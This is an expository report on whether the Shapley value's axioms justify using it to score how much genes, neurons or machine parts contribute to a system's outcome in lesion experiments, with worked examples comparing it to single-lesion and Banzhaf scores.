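# Do the Shapley Axioms Suit the Attribution of Outcomes to System Components?

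## What does it mean to attribute an outcome to a system's components?

Component attribution means giving each part of a system a number for how much it contributes to an outcome of the whole system. The parts can be genes in a yeast cell, regions of a brain, neurons in an artificial network or pieces of a machine. The outcome can be anything an experimenter can measure, such as a growth rate, a game score or whether the machine runs. Experimenters usually get the numbers by switching parts off and seeing how the outcome changes.

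The best-known formula for turning such experiments into scores comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for dividing what players gain by cooperating. He proved that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions on the players' shares, the Shapley axioms. Biologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers later applied the rule to components and adopted the axioms as the reason to trust it.

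### Switching components off

In this report, a component is any part that an experimenter can switch off or weaken. Switching a component off is called a *lesion* or an *ablation*. The experimenter has to specify the method, because different methods can give different results for the same component. A gene can be deleted, for example, while an artificial neuron's output is commonly held at zero or at its average.

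Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components. After some lesions, the components still working form the *intact set* $S$, and $v(S)$ is the outcome the experimenter then measures. So $v(N)$ is the outcome of the whole system and $v(\emptyset)$ is the outcome with everything switched off. Game theorists call the components "players" and the intact set a "coalition". There are $2^n$ possible intact sets, so measuring the outcome for every one takes 8 measurements with three components and over a million with twenty.

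Consider, for example, a system made up of a lamp, C, and two batteries, A and B, either of which can light the lamp alone. The outcome is 1 if the lamp and at least one battery work, and 0 otherwise.

| Intact set | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The *marginal contribution* of a component $i$ to an intact set $S$ that lacks it is the difference it makes when it joins:

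$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

Battery A has a marginal contribution of 1 to the set {C}, because adding it lights the lamp. Its marginal contribution to {B, C} is 0, because the lamp is already on. Attribution is difficult because "How much does A contribute?" has several true answers, depending on what else is working, but a score is a single number.

### Why one lesion at a time misleads

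The oldest answer is to remove one component from the whole system and record the loss. This *single-lesion score* is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. For the lamp, C scores 1 and each battery scores 0. Each zero is the correct loss from removing one battery, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that both batteries are unimportant, because the lamp goes out when both are removed.

Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, measured how often this happens in a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. The model calculates the fastest growth the cell can reach with any chosen genes deleted. Deleting genes one at a time implicated 131 of them in growth, while deleting them in combinations implicated 215. The extra genes mattered little to growth, since about 95% of the total credit went to 101 essential genes, each of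 which the cell needs to survive. Growth requires all of the cell's ingredients at once, so genes without a backup get most of the credit.

The results changed when the researchers considered each of the 41 ingredients separately. Single deletions revealed a role for 148 genes in at least one of these tasks, and combined deletions revealed a role for 341. In some tasks, single deletions revealed only a fifth of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for just 40% of the credit. Deutscher and colleagues also give the opposing argument that a gene with a backup may really be less important to the organism, since the cell can lose it with little harm and random mutations will rarely destroy both copies. The batteries' scores of zero are too low, but that doesn't mean a battery should score as high as the lamp.

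Single lesions can also mislead for reasons other than backups. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 neurons to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score, yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

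Neuron 0 triggers the action "do nothing", and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, an input from another neuron drives up neuron 0's activity and the player freezes. If the experimenter also removes that input, or removes neuron 0 entirely, the player never freezes and the score recovers. In animals, too, a second brain lesion sometimes restores an ability that the first one destroyed. When Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned neurons and connections in many combinations and averaged the results, neuron 0 moved to the top of the ranking, and the input that drives it received a negative attribution score.

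Even a good attribution score measures only how much the outcome depends on a component. Finding out what the component does takes further work. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors seemed specific to one game, but they weren't, because a transistor performs a simple operation that all kinds of programs use. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that their own method has this limit, and they used its scores to decide which connections to study closely.

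### The Shapley value

Once an experimenter has measured many intact sets, some rule has to boil them down to one number per component. The Shapley value does it by averaging marginal contributions, and the easiest way to see which average it takes is to run the lesions backwards. Start with everything off. Switch the components on one by one in a random order, and note how much the outcome changes at each step. A component's Shapley value is the average change at its own step over all $n!$ possible orders:

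$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\Big],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $R$. The lamp has six orders:

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
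| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In each of the six orders in which the components can be added, the component that makes the lamp work gets the 1. That is C in four of the orders. Each battery gets the 1 in only one order, when C comes first and that battery second. Averaging over the six orders gives C 2/3 and each battery 1/6.

The same number has a second form, which sums over intact sets:

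$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument that links the two formulas. A set $S$ comes immediately before $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$ and the remaining components in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. Grouping the orders by the set that precedes $i$ turns one formula into the other. With three components, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. Battery A contributes 1 to {C} and 0 to every other set, so it gets 1/6. The lamp contributes 1 to {A}, to {B} and to {A, B}, so it gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

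A large system has too many orders to run through them all, so researchers average over a random sample. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders.

The single-lesion score is also an average over orders. Deutscher and colleagues define a family of scores that average a component's contribution over only those orders where it is among the last $k$ to be switched on, so the experimenter never needs more than $k$ lesions at once. With $k = 1$ the component always comes last, which gives its single-lesion score. With $k = n$ the score is the Shapley value. For the lamp, $k = 1$ gives 1 to C and 0 to each battery, $k = 2$ gives 1 to C and 1/4 to each battery, and $k = 3$ gives the 2/3 and 1/6 from the table. The batteries' scores rise at $k = 2 $ because the average then includes cases where the other battery is already gone. C's score falls only at $k = 3$, which adds the case where both batteries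 are gone.

### The four axioms

Many other averages are possible, but a list of axioms distinguishes the Shapley value from them. An axiom here is a condition that a rule $\phi$ must meet for every possible $v$. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the standard four: efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the condition on null players, which is a special case of the dummy axiom below.

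*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the difference between the whole system and the fully ablated one:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

For partners in a business, this meant handing out the entire profit and no more. Many texts write only $v(N)$ on the right because they assume that $v(\emptyset)$ is zero. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains, subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every outcome leaves all marginal contributions unchanged, so the assumption loses no generality.

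*Symmetry* requires that interchangeable components get equal shares. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Two partners who add the same amount to every group they could join get the same pay, whatever their names or standing. The two batteries meet this condition, so they get equal shares.

The *dummy* axiom covers components that do not interact with any others. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) + c$ for every $S$ without $i$, where $c$ is a fixed amount, then $\phi_i(v) = c$. A partner who adds the same sum to any group receives that sum, even if it is zero. Many papers state only the case $c = 0$ and use the term "null player" for a component that adds nothing, such as a decorative sticker on the lamp.

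*Additivity* compares two outcome measures, $v$ and $w$, on the same components:

$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w).$$

Under additivity, each partner in two joint ventures receives the same total whether the accountant settles the ventures separately or pools them first. Some authors ask for *linearity*, which also requires every share to double when every outcome doubles.

Fields use the names of these properties differently, which can mislead readers. Fakhar and Hilgetag list "additivity" as a property of the Shapley value, but they define it as the shares summing to the network's overall performance, which is efficiency. In the literature on explaining a model's predictions, which Sarpong and Commey survey, an "additive" method is likewise one whose scores sum to the right total, and "completeness" and "local accuracy" are other names for the same requirement. The distinction matters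 because a rule can have efficiency without additivity, or additivity without efficiency.

### From players to neurons

Shapley himself asked what a game is worth to someone who has yet to play it. His 1953 paper opens by observing that game theory assumes players can evaluate every prospect before them (quoted in the textbook chapter *The Shapley Value*, 2007). Having to play a game is one such prospect, so a player needs a way to put a number on it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described this number as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Hart compares it to the utility of a gamble.

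Economists also read the formula as a recommendation about how much each person should be paid. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls it a good normative answer to the problem of division, on the principle that people who contribute more to their groups should get more. In both readings, the recipient is a person who either wants to know what to expect or has a claim to a fair share.

The Shapley value came to be applied to system components through neuroscience. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov, Segev and colleagues (2003) studied small evolved neural networks that control simulated creatures. They gave each neuron a score without appealing to fairness, choosing the scores that best predicted the network's performance after several lesions at once. These predictions were much better than those from single lesions. A year later, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues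 (2004), a group that included two of the same researchers, justified their scores by fairness instead. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats the measured performance under each combination of lesions as the worth of a coalition and scores each element by its Shapley value. The group tried the method on a model of the neurons that drive a lamprey's swimming and on experiments in which researchers had temporarily shut down parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

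Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, extended the method to gene deletions and to laser surgery on worms. Real experiments rarely cover every combination. Eight pairs of the worm's sensory neurons can be left intact in 256 combinations, and the data covered 31, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest. Deutscher and colleagues used the same analysis for their yeast model, and Fakhar and Hilgetag used it for their game-playing network. In machine learning, the Shapley value first became popular for scoring the *inputs* of a model, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers have since applied it to the internal parts of deep networks. Neuron Shapley, for example, scores an image classifier's filters.

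The language of fairness carried over from game theory to the study of system components. Kaufman and colleagues call the Shapley value "the unique fair measure" of an element's contribution. Deutscher and colleagues go further and treat it as the true contribution. They report that single deletions had a mean relative error of 45% for growth, where error means distance from the Shapley value. That figure counts against single deletions only if the reader already accepts the Shapley axioms.

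As a different kind of evidence, Deutscher and colleagues grouped the 41 tasks by which genes took part in each. When they used data from combined deletions, the amino acids fell into one group and the pyrimidines (some of the building blocks of DNA) into another, as a biochemist would group them. Data from single deletions did not produce these groups. The test used only whether a gene took part in a task, not the size of its share, so it gives a good reason to lesion components in combination but has little bearing on how to weight the results. Deutscher and colleagues say that their findings stay qualitatively similar under other averages from the same family, including the Banzhaf value, which weights every set of intact components equally.

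The case for the Shapley value in particular rests on its axioms, which began as conditions on what players receive. Partners have to divide exactly the profit they made, because they cannot spend money that does not exist and will quarrel over any that is left undivided. If two partners contribute equally, either can complain about getting less than the other. When a researcher scores the components of a network, nobody gets paid. A share of 1/6 cannot be unfair to a battery, and nobody would lose money if the scores added up to more or less than the total. What, then, could justify requiring component scores to satisfy axioms written for payment?

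## Why do the four axioms lead to the Shapley value?

Researchers cite the four axioms together because only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all of them. This uniqueness theorem covers any function that assigns a number to every set of components, so it applies to lesion data as well as to business partners. The short proof shows which axiom determines which part of a score.

### Breaking a system into all-or-nothing pieces

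Take a set $T$ of components and imagine a system whose outcome is 1 if all of $T$ work and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*:

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \subseteq S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A lamp with a single battery is a unanimity game, because it needs both parts. More complicated systems are weighted sums of such games:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq N} d_T\, u_T(S).$$

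The weight $d_T$ is the *Harsanyi dividend* of $T$, after the economist John Harsanyi. To find the dividends, start with single components and work up to larger sets, giving each set whatever part of its outcome the smaller sets inside it have not already explained:

$$d_T = v(T) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} d_R.$$

Each dividend follows from $v$ and the dividends before it, so there is exactly one way to break $v$ up.

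In the example of the lamp C with two batteries, no component lights the lamp alone, and neither do the two batteries together, so those dividends are 0. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} each have a dividend of 1. With all three components the outcome is still 1, but the two pairs already account for 2, so the dividend of {A, B, C} is −1. If each letter stands for 1 when that component works and 0 when it doesn't, then

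$$v = AC + BC - ABC.$$

The last term corrects for counting the light twice when both batteries work.

Now consider one piece, $d_T u_T$, by itself. Components outside $T$ never change its outcome, so the dummy axiom gives them nothing. Any two members of $T$ are interchangeable, because the outcome is 0 if either is missing, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes the shares add up to $d_T$. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $d_T/|T|$, and this holds for negative dividends too. Additivity then puts the pieces back together:

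$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d_T}{|T|}.$$

| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $AC$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $BC$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $-ABC$ | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

These are the scores that came from averaging over the six orders.

So far the argument shows only that no other rule can satisfy the four axioms. The Shapley value does satisfy them, because it averages each component's marginal contributions over all orders. In any order, the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the averages do too. A component that always adds $c$ has an average of $c$. Any component's marginal contribution under $v + w$ is the sum of its contributions under $v$ and $w$, so its averages also add. If two components are interchangeable, swapping their places in every order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal.

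The piece $-ABC$ describes a device whose outcome drops to −1 when all three components work. Nobody has such a device, so an experimenter might object that an axiom about it shouldn't constrain the scores of a real lamp. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) largely answers this objection by showing that the axioms need to hold only for $v$, its subgames, and the games obtained by adding and subtracting these. A subgame is the same system with some components permanently removed. $AC$ describes the lamp without battery B, $BC$ describes it without battery A, and subtracting both from the outcomes of the whole lamp leaves $-ABC$. Every piece therefore comes from measurements on one real device, although the experimenter still has to accept the axioms for differences between measurements.

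However, Shapley's axioms can fail to single out one rule if the range of systems is too narrow. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that this happens when the axioms apply only to systems where adding a component always improves the outcome. Every component of such a system contributes something, so the null-player condition never applies, and an equal split among all components satisfies the other axioms.

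### What each axiom rules out

If we drop any one axiom, rules other than the Shapley value also satisfy the remaining three. For each axiom, the table gives one such rule, using the lamp with a decorative sticker added.

| Axiom dropped | Rule | A | B | C | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Dummy | Equal split among all components | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
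| Symmetry | Contributions in the fixed order C, A, B, sticker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Additivity | Dummies get what they add, the rest split equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Without efficiency, the members of $T$ still get equal shares of each piece, but the other axioms don't fix the size of those shares. The Banzhaf scores, for example, add up to 5/4. Without additivity, the other axioms determine the scores for each unanimity game but not for a system made up of several.

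Symmetry across every possible $v$ makes all $n!$ orders count equally. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* cites a 1988 theorem by Robert Weber that describes the rules allowed without symmetry. If a rule must still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player condition, and must give no component a negative share when adding components never makes the outcome worse, then the allowed rules are exactly the averages over orders, with any probabilities assigned to the orders. For example, a rule could put the lamp first every time, or last every time.

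### Young's route: a score depends only on a component's own lesions

Additivity looks the most like bookkeeping of the four axioms, and the Shapley value can be derived without it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced both additivity and dummy with one condition, *strong monotonicity*: if component $i$'s marginal contribution to every intact set is at least as large under $v$ as under $w$, then $\phi_i(v) \geq \phi_i(w)$. Only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together. (This result is usually cited from the version Young published in 1985.)

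The condition is quite appealing as a claim about lesions. Suppose a researcher measures the loss from lesioning C in the otherwise intact system and with every combination of other components already removed, then does the same in a second system. If every loss is at least as large in the second system as in the first, the condition requires C to score at least as high there. If all the losses match, C must have the same score in both systems, however else they differ.

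Some natural scores break this condition, such as Banzhaf scores converted to percentages. In the lamp example, the conversion gives each battery 20% and the lamp 60%, which restores the fixed total. But each percentage now also depends on the other components' contributions, so a battery can lose credit merely because the lamp's contributions grew. That is a fault in a measure of what the battery does, but unavoidable in a measure of its importance relative to everything else.

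Young's proof removes pieces from $v$ one at a time, and the lamp shows how. Battery A plays no part in $BC$, so deleting that piece leaves all of A's marginal contributions unchanged. A must therefore score the same in the smaller system

$$w = AC - ABC,$$

whose outcome is 1 only when A and C work and B does not. B plays no part in $AC$, so B's score in $w$ must equal its score in $-ABC$ alone. There all three components are interchangeable and the total is −1, so B gets −1/3. The total for $w$ is 0, which leaves 1/3 for A and C. These two are interchangeable in $w$, so each gets 1/6. Battery A's score in the original system is therefore 1/6, battery B's is the same by symmetry, and efficiency leaves 2/3 for C. At no point did the argument add the scores of two systems.

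Young also observes that the proof uses only part of strong monotonicity, that a component with equal marginal contributions under two outcome measures gets equal scores. Dummy and additivity together imply this. If $i$ makes the same contributions under $v$ and $w$, it contributes nothing under $v - w$ and gets zero there, so its two scores are equal. Someone who doubts that scores should add up across outcome measures therefore can't avoid the Shapley value by rejecting additivity alone. They would also have to reject efficiency, symmetry, or the idea that a component's score depends only on what happens when that component is lesioned.

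### Symmetry is not redundant

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. They justified it with three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name, consistency is strong monotonicity, and missingness gives zero to inputs that are absent. They wrongly stated that symmetry, the remaining axiom in Young's theorem, was redundant.

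The three properties do not uniquely determine the Shapley value, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model multiplies three inputs, $x_1 x_2 x_3$, each of which is either 0 or 1. In the case being explained, all three are 1, which is a rare value for each of them. A fixed-order rule switches the inputs on in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and credits each with the change at its own step. The third input gets essentially all the credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally among the three. Yet the fixed-order rule has all three properties. Its scores add up to the right total, absent inputs get zero, and each score is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when the input's contributions rise.

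Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, confirmed the correction with an even smaller case. Two inputs produce 1 each when alone and 3 together, so adding them in a fixed order credits the first with 1 and the second with 2. Van Batenburg also found the error in the original proof, where Lundberg and Lee swap the labels of two inputs, a step that is valid only if the rule is already symmetric. The theorem holds once symmetry is restored as an axiom, but *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the version without it.

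An experimenter could use the fixed-order rule in a lesion study by restoring the parts of a network in one set sequence and recording the gain at each step. This would take far fewer measurements than the Shapley value requires. Of Young's three conditions, only symmetry gives a reason to object. With the order C, A, B, the rule gives battery A all the credit and battery B none, although the two are interchangeable in every lesion experiment.

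### Myerson's route: equal effects on each other's scores

The economist Roger Myerson reached the Shapley value from a principle about bargaining. Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, studied players who can threaten to withdraw their cooperation. Under a rule with *balanced contributions*, a player who withdraws costs any other player exactly as much as that player could cost them by withdrawing. Write $\phi_i(S)$ for component $i$'s score in the system that consists only of $S$. The condition is then

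$$\phi_i(S) - \phi_i(S \setminus \{j\}) = \phi_j(S) - \phi_j(S \setminus \{i\})$$

for every $S$ and every pair $i, j$ in it. With efficiency in each of these smaller systems, it yields the Shapley value.

For the lamp, one can work out the scores starting with the smallest systems. A component alone produces nothing and scores 0. In the system {A, C}, both components must gain equally from each other's presence, so each scores 1/2. The same holds for {B, C}, while in {A, B} both components score 0. In the full system the two batteries must score the same amount, say $x$. Removing C lowers a battery's score from $x$ to 0, so removing that battery must also lower C's score by $x$. Without that battery C scores 1/2, so in the full system it scores $1/2 + x$. The three scores add up to 1, so $x = 1/6$.

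Balanced contributions is harder to defend than strong monotonicity when read as a claim about lesions. A battery is useless without the lamp, but the lamp still works without one of its batteries. The condition treats these dependences as equal because removing either component lowers the other's score by 1/6. That is the battery's entire score but only a quarter of the lamp's. Players who can walk away from a deal have a reason to compare absolute losses, but components don't bargain, so a researcher needs another reason to prefer absolute losses to proportional ones.

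Myerson regarded equal gains as an assumption too, because it requires a common scale for different people's benefits. He also allowed unequal weights on the gains and proved that each choice of positive weights produces exactly one rule, just as equal weights produce only the Shapley value. If the lamp's gains and losses count double, for example, the lamp gets 7/15 and each battery gets 4/15.

### How much uniqueness proves

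Rival rules also have uniqueness theorems. *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014) shows that two axioms single out the Banzhaf value. The first is the dummy axiom. The second requires component $i$'s score to stay the same when the outcome rises for one intact set containing $i$ and falls by the same amount for another set containing $i$, whatever the sizes of the two sets. A researcher who sees no reason for the size of an intact set to matter could find this second axiom at least as natural as efficiency.

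The theorems also take $v$ as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi show how much the result depends on the choice of $v$. In one of their examples, a model outputs $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. To switch an input off, they average the model's output over the data that match the remaining inputs. In their data, $x = 5$ occurs only when $y = 5$, so knowing that $x = 5$ reveals $y$, and $x$ receives half the credit for a prediction that doesn't depend on it. The dummy axiom holds for $v$, because adding $x$ changes the value of $v$, but it fails for the model itself. For components, the choice of lesion method matters just as much, because it determines the $v$ to which the axioms apply.

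Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Shapley's theorem should be read the same way. Someone who has good reasons to want all four properties in a component score must use the Shapley value, but those reasons have to come from the score's purpose and how the components work together, not from the proof.

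## Must the components' shares add up to the whole outcome?

Business partners need the efficiency axiom because they have one sum of money to divide. But the axiom is optional even in game theory. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) call it natural for fair division but drop it when the task is to describe the prospects of playing a particular role in a game. Scoring a battery seems much closer to describing a role than to dividing a profit.

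The efficiency axiom matters only when components interact, as the lamp and its batteries do. If two generators supply 50 and 30 kilowatts regardless of what else is running, their scores are 50 and 30 by the dummy axiom alone, and these already add up to the total of 80.

### Influence or a share of a prize

Political scientists have had the same argument about votes. They often measure voting power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a system whose outcome is 1 if the voters in favor can pass a bill and 0 if they can't. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, distinguish two meanings of "power". *I-power* is a voter's potential influence over whether the bill passes. *P-power* is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. In their view, the Shapley–Shubik index measures P-power and the Banzhaf value measures I-power,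 and for decades the field mistakenly treated influence as a share of a prize.

Most votes have no prize to divide. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that the winning side can't split a law's consequences among its members. Similarly, a component influences the outcome without owning part of it, so no sixth of the lamp's light belongs to battery A.

Efficiency can hide differences in influence. Suppose two machines have three identical parts each. The first runs only if all three parts work, while the second runs if any two do. Every part has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both machines, because three identical parts must split a total of 1. But losing one part stops the first machine and leaves the second running, so the single-lesion scores are 1 and 0. The Banzhaf scores are 1/4 and 1/2, which reverses the order, because they also average over states in which other parts are already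 off, and in those states adding one part can't start the first machine. Both scores still differ between the machines, while the Shapley value does not. Felsenthal and Machover make the same complaint about committees, where the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of $n$ members $1/n$ under both unanimity and majority rule.

Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, reply that the Shapley–Shubik index doesn't need a prize either. If voters join the "yes" side in random order, the index is a voter's probability of turning defeat into victory. That is a good description of influence, and they are right that a formula's origin doesn't determine its meaning. However, on their reading the scores add up to 1 only because each order has exactly one such voter, which gives no reason to require every measure of influence to add up to 1.

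### What remains without efficiency

Dubey and colleagues worked out which rules survive when efficiency goes. They keep linearity and symmetry. They also require that no component get a negative score if adding components never makes the outcome worse, and that components which never interact get exactly what they add. A rule that meets these conditions is a *semivalue*, and it always has the form

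$$\psi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p_{|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad p_s = \int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}\, d\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. Each distribution gives one semivalue, and each semivalue comes from exactly one distribution. To read the formula, draw a number $t$ from $\xi$ and let every other component work with probability $t$, independently of the rest. The score is component $i$'s expected marginal contribution to the resulting set.

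For a system of one fixed size, any non-negative weights would work, as long as they add up to 1 over all the intact sets. The distribution is needed because a semivalue has to cover systems of every size, and adding a useless component, like the sticker on the lamp, must not change the other scores. Each old set then becomes two new ones, with and without the sticker, whose weights must add up to the old weight. One of the proofs uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to show that weights that can be extended this way to ever larger systems must come from some $\xi$.

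For the lamp, battery A makes a difference when C works and B doesn't, which has probability $t(1-t)$. C makes a difference when at least one battery works, which has probability $1-(1-t)^2$. The three scores therefore add up to $4t - 3t^2$ for a fixed $t$.

| Rule | Value of $t$ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion score | always 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | always 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
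| A weighted Banzhaf value | always 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 7/16 | 13/16 |
| Shapley value | any number from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

The single-lesion scores happen to add up to 1 here, but in the machine that needs all three parts they add up to 3. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores add up to the whole outcome in every system.

### Why the Banzhaf scores add up to 5/4

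The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Adding C changes the outcome for three of the four sets it can join, and adding either battery changes it for one of four, so C scores 3/4 and each battery scores 1/4.

The extra quarter comes from counting some states toward more than one component's value, not from extra light. Turnovec and colleagues explain such totals with a committee that has the same structure as the lamp. Its parties have 50, 30 and 20 votes and a bill needs 51, so the large party is indispensable and either of the others completes the majority. Call a component *critical* in some state of the system if switching it on or off would change the outcome. With only C on, both batteries are critical, because either one would light the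 lamp. With C and one battery on, those two are critical. In each of the four states A, B, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, only C is critical, and with everything off no component is. That makes 10 critical components across 8 states, or 5/4 per state. A component's Banzhaf value is the fraction of states in which it is critical, so the three values also add up to 5/4.

The total can also be tiny. If a machine needs all ten of its parts, each part is critical in only 2 of the 1,024 states, and the ten scores add up to about 0.02. Such low scores seem absurd for parts the machine can't run without, but rescaling them wouldn't fix the problem, which comes from averaging over states in which most of the machine is off.

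### What a fixed total is good for

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, doubt that most of Shapley's axioms justify much for explaining machine-learning models, but they defend efficiency. This axiom ties the scores to the quantity under study. If a researcher wants to explain why a model's accuracy fell by 30 points, scores that add up to 30 are an answer, while scores that add up to 41 need further explanation. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) likewise recommends efficiency for allocating a total, as in cost-sharing or explaining a prediction.

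This argument supports requiring the shares to add up to a fixed total, but it doesn't single out the Shapley value. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that every average over the orders in which components are switched on is efficient, whatever probabilities it gives those orders.

Checking the total can expose an error in the calculation, but it cannot reveal a component missing from the list. Suppose an experimenter forgets that the lamp is a component and lesions only the batteries. Each battery then gets a Shapley value of 1/2, and the total is still exactly 1. For components, this weakens the argument, cited in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), that efficiency is a check on complete accounting, which matters when people use the scores as numbers and not just to find the top item.

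Efficiency does have a real bookkeeping advantage. If the scores have the right total both in the whole system and after any one lesion, then the loss from removing component $i$ breaks down exactly:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \phi_i(N) + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\phi_j(N) - \phi_j(N \setminus \{i\})\big].$$

The first term is $i$'s own score, and the rest is the difference its presence makes to the other scores. Battery A has a Shapley value of 1/6. Its presence raises C's score from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers B's from 1/2 to 1/6. The sum is $1/6 + 1/6 - 1/3 = 0$, which is A's single-lesion score. This zero is misleading because the credit A takes from B cancels both A's own credit and the credit it adds to C. Casajus and Huettner (2018), in *Decomposition of solutions and the Shapley value*, use decompositions of this kind to give foundations for both the Shapley value and the single-lesion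 score, which they call the "naive solution".

Efficient scores are also easy to read as percentages, at least for a system like the lamp, where C accounts for 67% of the outcome. This breaks down once some scores are negative, because the others must then exceed 100% between them. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to choosing among such scores when explaining AI, give a three-input example in which the outcome is 0 when all the inputs are present, when none is, and when only the first is, and 1 otherwise. The Shapley values are −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They add up to 0, as efficiency demands, and a percentage of 0 means nothing. (Whether $v(\emptyset)$ is a sensible starting point for the total is a separate problem.)

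### What a fixed total costs

Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing shares between systems. Their example is about voting, but it can be adapted to pumps. Suppose a plant needs all three of its connected pumps to run, and a fourth pump is unconnected. Each of the three has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, which is 1/3 of the total. An engineer then connects the fourth pump so that the plant can run on any three of the four. Pump 1's Banzhaf value rises to 3/8, but its share of the total falls to 1/4 because the other pumps' values rise too. Someone who compared only the shares would wrongly conclude that pump 1 had lost influence.

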